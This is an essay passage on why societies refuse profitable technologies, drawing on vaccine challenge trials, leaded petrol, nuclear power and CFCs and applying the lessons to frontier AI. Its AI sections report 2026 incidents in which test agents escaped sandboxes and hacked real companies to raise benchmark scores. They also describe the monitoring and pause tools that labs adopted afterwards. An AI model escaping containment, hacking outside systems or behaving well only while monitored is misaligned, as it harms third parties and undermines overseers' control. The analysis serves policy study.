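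The two-month estimate generously assumes that researchers could have been ready to start a challenge trial by July 2020, about half a year after scientists identified the virus. They would first have had to produce the virus to a medical standard and work out a suitable dose, which Heninger says typically takes at least 12 to 18 months, though it could take as little as eight. Some doctors also doubted that the trials were worth the risk. In Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, the infectious disease specialist Kirsten Lyke pointed out that the United States had managed to run ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 participants per vaccine.

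Pfizer and Moderna each took in tens of billions of dollars from their vaccines, and Heninger thinks either could have made billions more by launching two months earlier. If the estimate is right, an extra $5 billion in profit would be only about 0.1% of the worldwide benefit, but it would still be a strong temptation for a company.

The penalty would probably have exceeded the extra profit. AI Impacts suggests that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, it would have lost its standing in the medical community and might not have survived. For a company worth $200 billion, even a 5% chance of ruin is an expected loss of $10 billion, twice the extra profit in this example.

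Companies could have asked for permission. In the United States, that decision is largely up to institutional review boards, the ethics committees that Congress created in 1974 after several scandals in medical research. Like other regulators, a board gets more blame for its mistakes than credit for its successes, and nobody can appeal its decision. For the board, *s* is close to zero and *P* is large, so refusing is the safe choice however much the trial is worth to others.

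### Doubts about who was tempted

Rick Korzekwa, who wrote AI Impacts' overview of these cases, sees the unclear incentives as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. The total value at stake was hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, but it is unclear who could have captured it, so the actual temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Korzekwa is less sure than Heninger that Pfizer or Moderna would have profited from launching earlier, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly.

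Nuclear power raises the same doubt. Some countries, including Germany, gave up considerable benefits when they abandoned it, but much of the benefit would have been better public health, which electricity companies cannot charge for.

Governments sometimes pursue benefits that no company can capture, for example by subsidising solar panels and funding research on obesity. Korzekwa also estimates that the United States could save tens of billions of dollars a year by replacing coal with nuclear power. So each of these cases probably involved some real temptation. But they mostly show that a refusal can last when a single actor would gain perhaps $10 billion a year. They offer little evidence about what happens when the decision-maker expects to gain ten or a hundred times as much.

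### Frontier AI: revenue and investment

The value of frontier AI is much easier to capture, as Korzekwa expected. Customers pay developers directly, by subscription or by usage. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent income scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). The company says it is growing rapidly.

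OpenAI also reportedly made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion, which was almost three times its revenue a year before (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). If *T* covered only that quarter, it would be negative, and OpenAI would have been better off stopping. The company and its investors carry on because they expect much larger revenues later, so for AI the formula has to cover many years of expected income and costs.

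Investment gives a better idea of what companies expect. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). The total is about $740 billion, up from roughly $410 billion in 2025. Not all of it is for AI, but recovering the whole sum over five years would take almost $150 billion a year, before any profit or spending on electricity and staff.

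By late October 2026, the four companies and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg figure reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

Such commitments make a refusal harder over time. *C* should include only costs that the actor can still avoid. A company that stops before building a data centre saves the whole price. Once the building is finished or the lease is signed, the company has to pay either way and would only lose the income by stopping. A project that looked marginal at the start can therefore become very tempting to continue halfway through, even if nobody expects it to earn more.

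In 2023, Korzekwa described the value at stake in the historical cases as large compared with AI. Annual funding for AI was then around $100 billion, while geoengineering might be worth trillions and the world spent about $2 trillion a year on defence. By 2026 the comparison had reversed, at least for money that particular actors could expect to receive. Four companies were spending about seven times AI's 2023 funding in one year, which is more than seventy times what Heninger thinks a large country would gain each year from geoengineering. They probably expect to earn more than that back. They may be wrong, and the spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. But companies act on what they expect to earn, so even an overoptimistic forecast makes refusal harder.

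### Medical gains and military advantage

Some of the largest expected benefits would go mostly to people who do not own shares in an AI company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he mentions losing his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei has an interest in high expectations because his company sells AI models, but the essay is not simply promotional, since it argues for slowing the development of new capabilities.

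If Amodei is even partly right, a permanent refusal would give up enormous benefits. A pause would give up less, because it would only delay most of the cures. Judging by Heninger's figures for vaccines, though, even two months can matter a great deal in a pandemic, and many people will die of cancer or heart disease during any year a cure is delayed. Developers would capture only part of this value, but patients and their families vote and would have good reason to oppose a refusal.

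Military advantage has almost the opposite distribution. A country that gets a better weapon than its rival gains at the rival's expense and keeps nearly all of the advantage, but the total value to the world can easily be zero or negative. If both get the weapon, each may end up poorer and no safer than before. A country that holds back while its rival proceeds also suffers a loss, which the basic formula leaves out. Including it means adding the size of the loss multiplied by the probability that the rival proceeds. President Truman reasoned in essentially this way about the hydrogen bomb. The added term can make *T* positive for both countries even when both would prefer that neither had the weapon.

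Armed forces already use AI on a large scale. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, an AI-enabled system called Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The number reflects the system's speed but is little evidence of whether the targets were the right ones. Still, few governments would want to face an opponent that fast without a similar system of their own. Amodei has the same worry about AI in general, writing that deciding not to build it may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

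Frontier AI does worse on this condition than any of the cases above. Companies expect to capture a large part of the commercial value, governments expect a military advantage, and the public has been promised cures.

### How much stronger models would add

The measured benefits of AI are smaller and less even than one would expect from the investment. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. Results are also mixed in programming, one of the most common uses of AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

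One explanation is that AI is worth less than its developers hope. Another is that organisations need time to change how they work. Only about a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). If slow adoption is the main problem, much of the value of today's models has yet to appear, and people could keep gaining from them for years even if nobody trained a stronger one.

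Refusing to train stronger models would still leave existing ones available, so the forgone benefit is only what stronger models would add. If, for illustration, existing models will eventually be worth $2 trillion a year and stronger ones would raise this to $3 trillion, the refusal would cost $1 trillion a year, or less if narrower AI systems could do some of the same work. But curing most major diseases may well require stronger models, in which case the loss would be much larger.

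A developer that stops training new models has more to lose if it stops alone than if its rivals stop too. Customers can switch whenever a rival releases a better model, and open-weight models are only months behind, so a company that stopped alone could lose much of the income from its existing models. If all the leading developers stopped together, each could keep selling its existing models and would save the cost of training new ones. That might even appeal to a company losing more than $10 billion a quarter, provided its investors would accept much slower growth than they paid for.

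## Whether harm can be seen and traced to its source

Harm to other people reduces the temptation to build a technology only if somebody holds the builder accountable for it. For that to happen, people usually have to notice the harm, trace it to the technology and blame a particular maker or user, and then an institution with enough power has to act. If each of these four steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only 41% of the time. In practice the steps are not independent, because a dramatic event tends to make all of them easier.

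Each step can fail. People may not notice damage that builds up slowly or is spread in small amounts across many people. They may notice it but be unable to separate one cause from several others. When many companies and officials contributed to the damage, each can blame another. There may be no institution with authority over the activity, or the one that exists may depend on the industry for evidence.

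### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol caused two kinds of harm, and people reacted to one much faster than the other. American companies began selling it in 1923 because the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924, five workers who handled the compound at a New Jersey plant died after severe hallucinations. Newspapers covered the deaths, New York City and several other places banned the fuel, and in May 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales. The US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined about 250 drivers and garage workers. In 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed.

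Exhaust from leaded petrol also did harm, by exposing nearly everyone to small amounts of lead. Few people had symptoms that a doctor would recognise, and researchers had no unexposed population for comparison. People also took in lead from paint, pipes and food cans, which made the harm harder to trace to petrol. The industry paid for much of the research.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The link to petrol became much clearer after average blood lead in the United States fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, while the use of lead in petrol fell by about half.

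By then, regulators had begun to cut the lead content, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. The deaths of five workers had interrupted sales within seven months, but the damage to children went on for most of a century. Governments sometimes act on diffuse harm sooner, as when they agreed to limit CFCs two years after scientists reported the ozone hole.

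### The regulator's incentives

Refusing is much easier for a nuclear regulator, which needs grounds to approve a plant, than it was for the 1926 committee, which was looking for grounds to prohibit leaded petrol. Korzekwa of AI Impacts also pointed out that blame is lopsided, because the public rarely criticises a regulator for blocking something that would have gone well.

Suppose a nuclear plant would prevent 100 deaths from air pollution over its lifetime and has a 1% chance of an accident that kills 500 people. On average, approving it saves 95 lives. Nobody can say which 100 people the cleaner air would save, but everyone would know who died in the accident. If the public blames the regulator for the accident and gives no credit for the cleaner air, the regulator sees only an expected loss of five lives, and refusing looks safer.

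The same bias can therefore help a refusal succeed and also make that refusal a mistake. The bias also requires an authority whose permission the developer needs. Korzekwa was unsure whether AI regulators would have such incentives, and thought something like the ethics committees that review medical research was worth considering.

### Three nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is the main case in which visible harm led countries to give up a valuable technology. Three accidents shaped its reputation.

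| Accident | Deaths | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | None confirmed | The US regulator tightened its safety rules |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | About 30 within months, and a disputed number of later cancers | Italy closed its four plants; many countries improved their shutdown systems |
| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | One that the government attributes to radiation, and many more linked to the evacuation | Germany set a date for closing its plants; Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some |

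Radiation is unusually easy to trace. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) recounts that the Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents about Chernobyl, but Sweden soon detected the fallout with air monitors and traced it to the Soviet Union. Within days the accident was news around the world.

Blame for the Chernobyl explosion spread to other nuclear plants. Italy had no reactors of the Chernobyl type, yet 70–80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions in a 1987 referendum. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) quotes an old industry saying, "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". If customers and voters judge all operators together, each operator has a selfish reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute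 to inspect one another's plants.

The reaction to nuclear power had little to do with the number of deaths. According to figures cited by AI Impacts, coal causes more than 800 times as many deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity as nuclear power (25 versus 0.03). Most of coal's victims die of illnesses that also have other causes, so their deaths never make the news. Visibility can't be the whole explanation, though, because dam collapses are also visible and have killed far more people than nuclear accidents, yet they are much less notorious. Heninger thinks that the association with nuclear weapons and an exaggerated fear of radioactivity also matter.

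Countries also reacted differently to the same accident. France still gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Its government adopted its nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a parliamentary debate, and protests there achieved much less than in Germany. The German movement began with local opposition to a planned plant at Wyhl and grew into national organisations, including the Green Party. By the time of the Fukushima accident, Germany already had a party that wanted to close the plants and could win votes with that position.

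### Germany's exit

In 2002 Germany adopted a plan to phase out nuclear power slowly. In September 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government agreed to let seven older plants run eight years longer than planned and ten newer ones 14 years longer, which would have kept the last one open until about 2037.

The electricity companies stood to gain about €73 billion in extra profit from the extension. *Erste Auswertung des am 5. September 2010 ausgehandelten Modells für die Laufzeitverlängerung* (Matthes, 2010), written for the environmental group WWF, calculated €58 billion if electricity prices stayed constant and €94 billion if they rose moderately. A fuel tax and other payments would have taken about €27 billion of the extra profit.

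Six months after the deal, an earthquake and tsunami caused the meltdowns at Fukushima. Huge protests followed in Germany, and the Greens won control of the state of Baden-Württemberg. Merkel's government decided to close every nuclear plant by 2022. The last ones shut down in April 2023, slightly late because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Fukushima was what people in AI policy call a warning shot, a harmful event that is less severe than the worst feared but changes what the public or officials will accept. It changed German policy even though no German plant had failed and Germany faced a negligible risk of a tsunami.

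The companies fought for compensation. Vattenfall, owned by the Swedish state, claimed €4.7 billion from Germany before an international tribunal and settled for €1.425 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros* reported that all four operators together received about €2.4 billion. That is about 3% of €73 billion, though the payments covered a narrower set of losses than those from the cancelled extension.

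Large private profits therefore did not prevent a refusal, mainly because the companies that would have earned them did not make the decision. The sums were still modest by the standards of AI, since €73 billion over 26 years is less than €3 billion a year.

The refusal also caused harm. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimate in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* that it cost society €3–8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution as coal plants ran more. An earlier version of their estimate, which AI Impacts uses, was about 1,100 deaths a year. These deaths are as hard to trace as other deaths from coal, and they did not lead to comparable protests.

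### Why American utilities stopped building

The United States never banned nuclear power, but it almost stopped building plants. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to AI Impacts. Heninger attributes this mostly to stricter safety rules, especially changes the regulator made during construction. In a popular account, Three Mile Island led to those rules and so to the industry's decline.

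The dates do not fit well with the view that the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 was the main cause of nuclear power's decline. Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out that utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978. About 40% of all cancellations came before 1979, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

Koomey and Hultman put more weight on economics. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it in ten years. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, growth fell to about 3%, which doubles demand in 23 years. Utilities aimed for spare capacity of 15–20% of peak demand, but between 1974 and 1984 they had 27–41%. Interest rates peaked at about 20%, and a 1978 law opened the electricity market to independent producers. In a later article, *Three Mile Island* (2013), they warned against blaming a whole industry's troubles on a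 single accident.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree, concluding that Three Mile Island halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. The accident may well have removed the industry's chance of a recovery, but it cannot explain the cancellations that came before it.

Regulation and economics are also hard to separate. At 10% interest, a debt grows by 61% over five years, so a rule that delays construction does far more damage when interest rates are high. Some of the added cost probably paid for safety that early plants should have had anyway. The American case mostly shows how tighter rules and a weak market can stop a technology. Germany and Italy are much better evidence that a visible accident can stop one.

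Chernobyl also had a clearer effect than Three Mile Island. Makarin and colleagues found an immediate and lasting drop in the growth of nuclear power, mainly in democracies. They also found that people with money at stake used the public's fear. In the United States, fossil-fuel companies increased their campaign contributions, and newspapers with more of the industry's advertising began to publish more anti-nuclear articles than others did. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. Worldwide nuclear capacity kept growing, though more slowly, according to GZERO Media (2026).

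### Fewer plants and slower learning

Builders of a new technology usually find ways to make it cheaper as they gain experience. The learning rate is the fraction by which the cost falls each time total capacity doubles. At a learning rate of 23%, for example, three doublings reduce the cost to 0.77³, or about 46% of the original.

That was the American rate for nuclear power until about 1967, according to *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (Lang, 2017). It then fell to minus 94%, so the cost almost doubled with each doubling of world capacity. Costs began rising later in the other countries Lang studied, except South Korea. It started building in 1972 and achieved a learning rate of 33%, so rising costs were not inevitable.

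Korzekwa argues that opposition and regulation reduced the number of plants and discouraged small experiments with new designs, so engineers had fewer chances to learn. Nuclear power stayed expensive, which gave utilities even less reason to order plants. This explains why costs remained high better than why they first rose, since they had already started rising in 1967, while new construction was still growing quickly.

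Lang estimates that nuclear power could have cost about a tenth as much by 2015 if the early trends had continued. The estimate extends a trend from the first 13 years for almost 50 more, so the true loss was probably smaller. But slow learning also affected safety. Makarin and colleagues found that operators kept old plants running past their planned retirement dates, and that these plants were more likely to have accidents. By limiting new construction, opponents of nuclear power indirectly prolonged the use of these more dangerous plants.

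Something similar could happen with AI if rules discouraged safer new designs, though developers can learn a lot from models they never release. Limiting deployment would therefore probably slow AI research less than it slowed nuclear engineering.

### Frontier AI: break-ins by agents

How well frontier AI meets this condition depends on the type of harm. It meets it best in the break-ins of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) entered real companies' systems during tests.

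On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. They hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a hacking test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

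Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which the model took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. Meta and Google later confirmed break-ins by their own models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

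The harm was harder to notice than to trace. Anthropic found its first three cases only by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which (about one in 23,500) involved a break-in, TechSpot reported. Once somebody looked, the harm was easy to trace because the developer had a record of what the model did. Outsiders without those records would have had a much harder time, so the public still depends on companies to search for harm and publish what they find.

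Blame was harder to assign. The models had done the hacking, but people had set up the tests badly and switched off the usual safeguards. Anthropic accepted both explanations, admitting a failure of operational security and finding that Claude Mythos 5 had kept believing it was in a simulation despite evidence to the contrary.

The incidents quickly changed how both companies work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI introduced tools that should alert its staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If nobody resolves the alert in that time, the tools pause the model automatically. Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts. Both companies paused some training for a few weeks and brought in METR, an independent group that evaluates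 AI models. Anthropic gave METR eight weeks at first and allowed employees to share confidential information with it.

Governments have moved more slowly. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, regulators could be unable to hold the companies responsible under the Act, even though everyone agrees on what happened.

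### A school strike and missing jobs

The strike on a school in Minab during the war on Iran killed about 120 children. It did far more harm than the break-ins, but AI's part in it is disputed. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The targeting system in use was Maven. Its American owner, Palantir, says there is no evidence that the software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

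Everybody could see the harm, but at least four parties may be to blame: the people who supplied the intelligence, the officers who approved the target, Palantir and Anthropic. The records that could show who was responsible are secret, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so there was no official account on which to base a new rule for military AI.

The possible harm to young workers is diffuse, much like the harm from lead in exhaust. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. An applicant who gets no reply can hardly tell whether AI was the reason, whereas someone who loses a job to AI may know it.

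Researchers try to isolate AI's effect on employment by comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to it. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

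These results could all be correct, since AI may affect countries differently. Companies' own explanations do not settle the question, because a company may prefer to mention AI rather than falling sales. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off well over a million people in a typical month. For now, the evidence on jobs gives legislators weak grounds for restricting frontier AI.

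### Harm that leaves no time to learn

The risk from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants. Closing one of Germany's 17 reactors removed perhaps a seventeenth of the risk from German reactors, and closing all of them left Germans safer even though France kept its own. Engineers could also learn from each accident, and after Chernobyl they studied and upgraded every reactor of the same type.

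Korzekwa warns that AI may be different, because a single powerful system might put the whole world at risk. A country that refused to build one would then be no safer if another country built one. And if the first serious accident were irreversible, nobody could learn from it. In that case, Korzekwa argues, even norms and rules as effective as those for nuclear power would not be enough.

One reply is that the warning shots have already begun. If limited incidents happen at an average rate of *a* per year and irreversible ones at a rate of *b*, the chance that a limited incident comes first is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is about 95% if limited incidents are twenty times as common. On this view, the break-ins of 2026 were limited incidents of this kind. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials,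 and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow it.

A warning shot can come before any harm. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this pushed the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry.

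But a warning helps only if the response reduces the risk of the later disaster, and *b* may rise quickly as models become more capable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. He wanted predictable slowdowns across the industry, "not just ad hoc decisions".

The next failure may also be of a different kind. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face break-in, concluded that the agents were trying to raise their scores and were not pursuing a longer-term scheme. Monitoring that catches a reckless agent during a test may not catch a more capable one that behaves well until it has a chance to do something worse.

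## Whether something else can do the same job

People who know that a technology is harmful may still keep it if nothing can replace it. With a good substitute, they lose only the difference in value between the two. If cooling food with one chemical is worth $100 billion a year, and cooling it with a safer but more expensive one is worth $95 billion, giving up the first costs $5 billion a year.

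A substitute can also lead producers to favor a ban. Suppose a company earns $20 million a year from an old product and could earn $50 million from a replacement that costs customers five times as much. Hardly anyone will buy the replacement while the old product is on sale, so the company defends the old one. A ban on the old product would create a market for the replacement, and the company would earn an extra $30 million a year. But the ban has to cover its rivals too, or customers will buy the old product from them.

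### The phase-out of CFCs

The standard example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once a safer substitute themselves. Around 1928, manufacturers began using them in refrigerators instead of chemicals that were poisonous or could catch fire. CFCs were cheap and very stable, and companies later put them in air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam and used them to clean microchips. By the mid-1970s the US company DuPont had more than half of the country's production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

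In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that this stability was a problem. CFCs last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. DuPont called the idea speculative but promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health.

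Spray cans were the first use of CFCs to be cut back. Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in non-essential sprays. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants did the same job for little or no extra money. Pielke points out in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Congress dealt first with the uses that already had substitutes.

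CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1980 the EPA proposed to limit the remaining uses, but the industry resisted, the incoming Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and scientists lowered their estimates of the damage. The EPA's finding that CFCs were dangerous still obliged it to act. When it didn't, an American environmental group sued and won a settlement that required a decision by 1986, according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*.

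In 1985 scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. They had expected a slow decline and could not yet explain the hole, but it alarmed the public. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, under which richer countries would halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Poorer countries could increase their use, up to a limit, for ten years before cutting it.

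The treaty also barred members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and members threatened to stop buying products made with CFCs from those countries. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing its customers. Without these restrictions, factories could have moved to a country outside the treaty and exported from there. The economist Scott Barrett credits the restrictions with solving the problem of enforcement.

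Governments tightened the treaty in London in 1990, when they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and tightened it again in Copenhagen in 1992. In London they also set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries help poorer ones pay for the switch. Poorer countries had argued that they should not have to pay for a problem that others had caused. Within a decade of the original agreement, world production and consumption of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%.

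### What the treaty cost

Sunstein argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol because it brought the country large benefits at low cost. He contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which richer countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The United States never ratified Kyoto. The Montreal estimates below are from the EPA, in 1985 dollars, and the Kyoto estimates are from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, in 1990 dollars.

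| Policy | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $170 |
| US makes the Montreal cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | $0.04 |
| US makes the Kyoto cuts alone | About zero | $325 billion | About zero |

The estimated benefits of the Montreal treaty are very uncertain because they rest on a projection that, without controls on CFCs, more than five million Americans would die of skin cancer by 2165. A rough worldwide estimate that Sunstein takes from a 1997 Canadian study is much less favorable, but still makes the treaty a bargain. For the years to 2060, it puts the benefits at about $1.1 trillion and the costs at $235 billion, or just under $5 of benefit per dollar of cost.

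Cheap substitutes explain only part of the contrast between Montreal and Kyoto. Kyoto's estimated cost to the United States was about 15 times Montreal's, and its estimated benefit was about 300 times smaller. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that Kyoto would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, which is one reason the benefit was so small. Deeper cuts would have achieved more, but countries had no cheap replacement for coal, oil and gas. In a reply to Sunstein, Magraw (2008) stressed that climate change comes from a much broader set of activities than ozone depletion does. CFCs had perhaps half a dozen main uses, which engineers could deal with one at a time.

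### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont led the industry's opposition to further CFC controls until 1986, when it supported a worldwide limit on production. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's commercial interests did much to change its position. The aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity, and for more than a decade producers could not raise their prices faster than inflation. Smith (1998) puts DuPont's after-tax profit on CFC sales in the early 1980s at about 3%, which would be $18 million a year on sales of $600 million. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue.

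DuPont expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. Customers could afford the increase because the refrigerant was a small part of the price of what they were buying. If, for illustration, a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a tenfold price increase would add $18, or less than 4%.

Fear of American regulation also gave DuPont a reason to support the treaty. If the EPA had acted alone, only American companies would have had to give up CFCs, and DuPont had already seen European producers gain market share after the aerosol ban. DuPont supported the treaty only once US officials could assure it that European companies would not gain an advantage.

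Scientific evidence also influenced DuPont, though the company probably exaggerated how much. In early 1988 it told a group of senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. In March a scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week or so DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs entirely. Its managers said they had not discussed the financial effects. But the company had already decided to base its future business on the replacements, so the new evidence mostly sped up an existing plan.

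Maxwell and Briscoe describe the result as a coalition of "the green and the greedy". It was not entirely stable. Electronics companies switched to cleaning with water or found ways to avoid cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the extra profits on CFCs and limited HCFCs, a family of replacements that still contain chlorine.

Another family, the HFCs, contains no chlorine but strongly warms the climate. Governments are now phasing them out too, and Courthouse News reported wide business support for the American rules. But a company that gains from one substitute can easily come to oppose the next, and the industry was less welcoming to competitors from outside it. The Intercept reported in 2018 that Chemours, a DuPont spinoff, sought the EPA's help in securing a "level playing field" against natural refrigerants.

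Smith also noticed that DuPont's statements about substitutes changed with its interests. When the company opposed regulation, it said there were no effective substitutes; when it wanted a treaty, it said it had them or could develop them; and when it wanted to keep selling CFCs, it said they did not yet cover every use. A producer's claims are therefore weak evidence of whether a substitute exists.

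### Whether the substitutes or the treaty came first

If governments can refuse a technology only once a good substitute is ready, the CFC case offers little hope for technologies that lack one. Sunstein holds that American manufacturers supported the Montreal Protocol because they had made significant progress on safe substitutes by 1986. This fits Barrett's 1994 theory that countries cooperate mainly when it costs them little, so a treaty adds little to what they would have done anyway.

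Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 potential CFC substitutes. The numbers were low and flat until 1987 and then climbed steeply. Relative to industrial chemicals with similar applications but no connection to ozone, patents mentioning the substitutes increased by about 400% and articles by more than 500%. A second method, which treated the 14 chemicals as a single group, gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%.

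Dugoua found that patenting of the substitutes rose gradually after governments signed the treaty, and many of the companies involved had never worked on these chemicals before. If companies had developed the substitutes earlier and kept them secret, patents should have spiked right after the signing, as each company rushed to file before a competitor did. DuPont and its competitor Allied did file a few important patents within weeks of the signing, so they probably had a small head start.

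DuPont's spending also supports this. According to Smith, the company spent $3–4 million a year on substitutes in the 1970s and nothing in the early 1980s. Its research spending on them, as a share of sales, didn't reach the company's normal level until 1988. By 1993 it had invested more than $500 million.

It is harder to say how much of this the treaty itself caused. Scientists firmly linked the ozone hole to CFCs in March 1988, six months after the signing, and companies would then have expected stricter rules with or without the treaty. Dugoua tested one rival explanation, pressure from consumers, by looking at substitutes used only in industrial processes that consumers never see. Patents rose sharply for most of those substitutes too.

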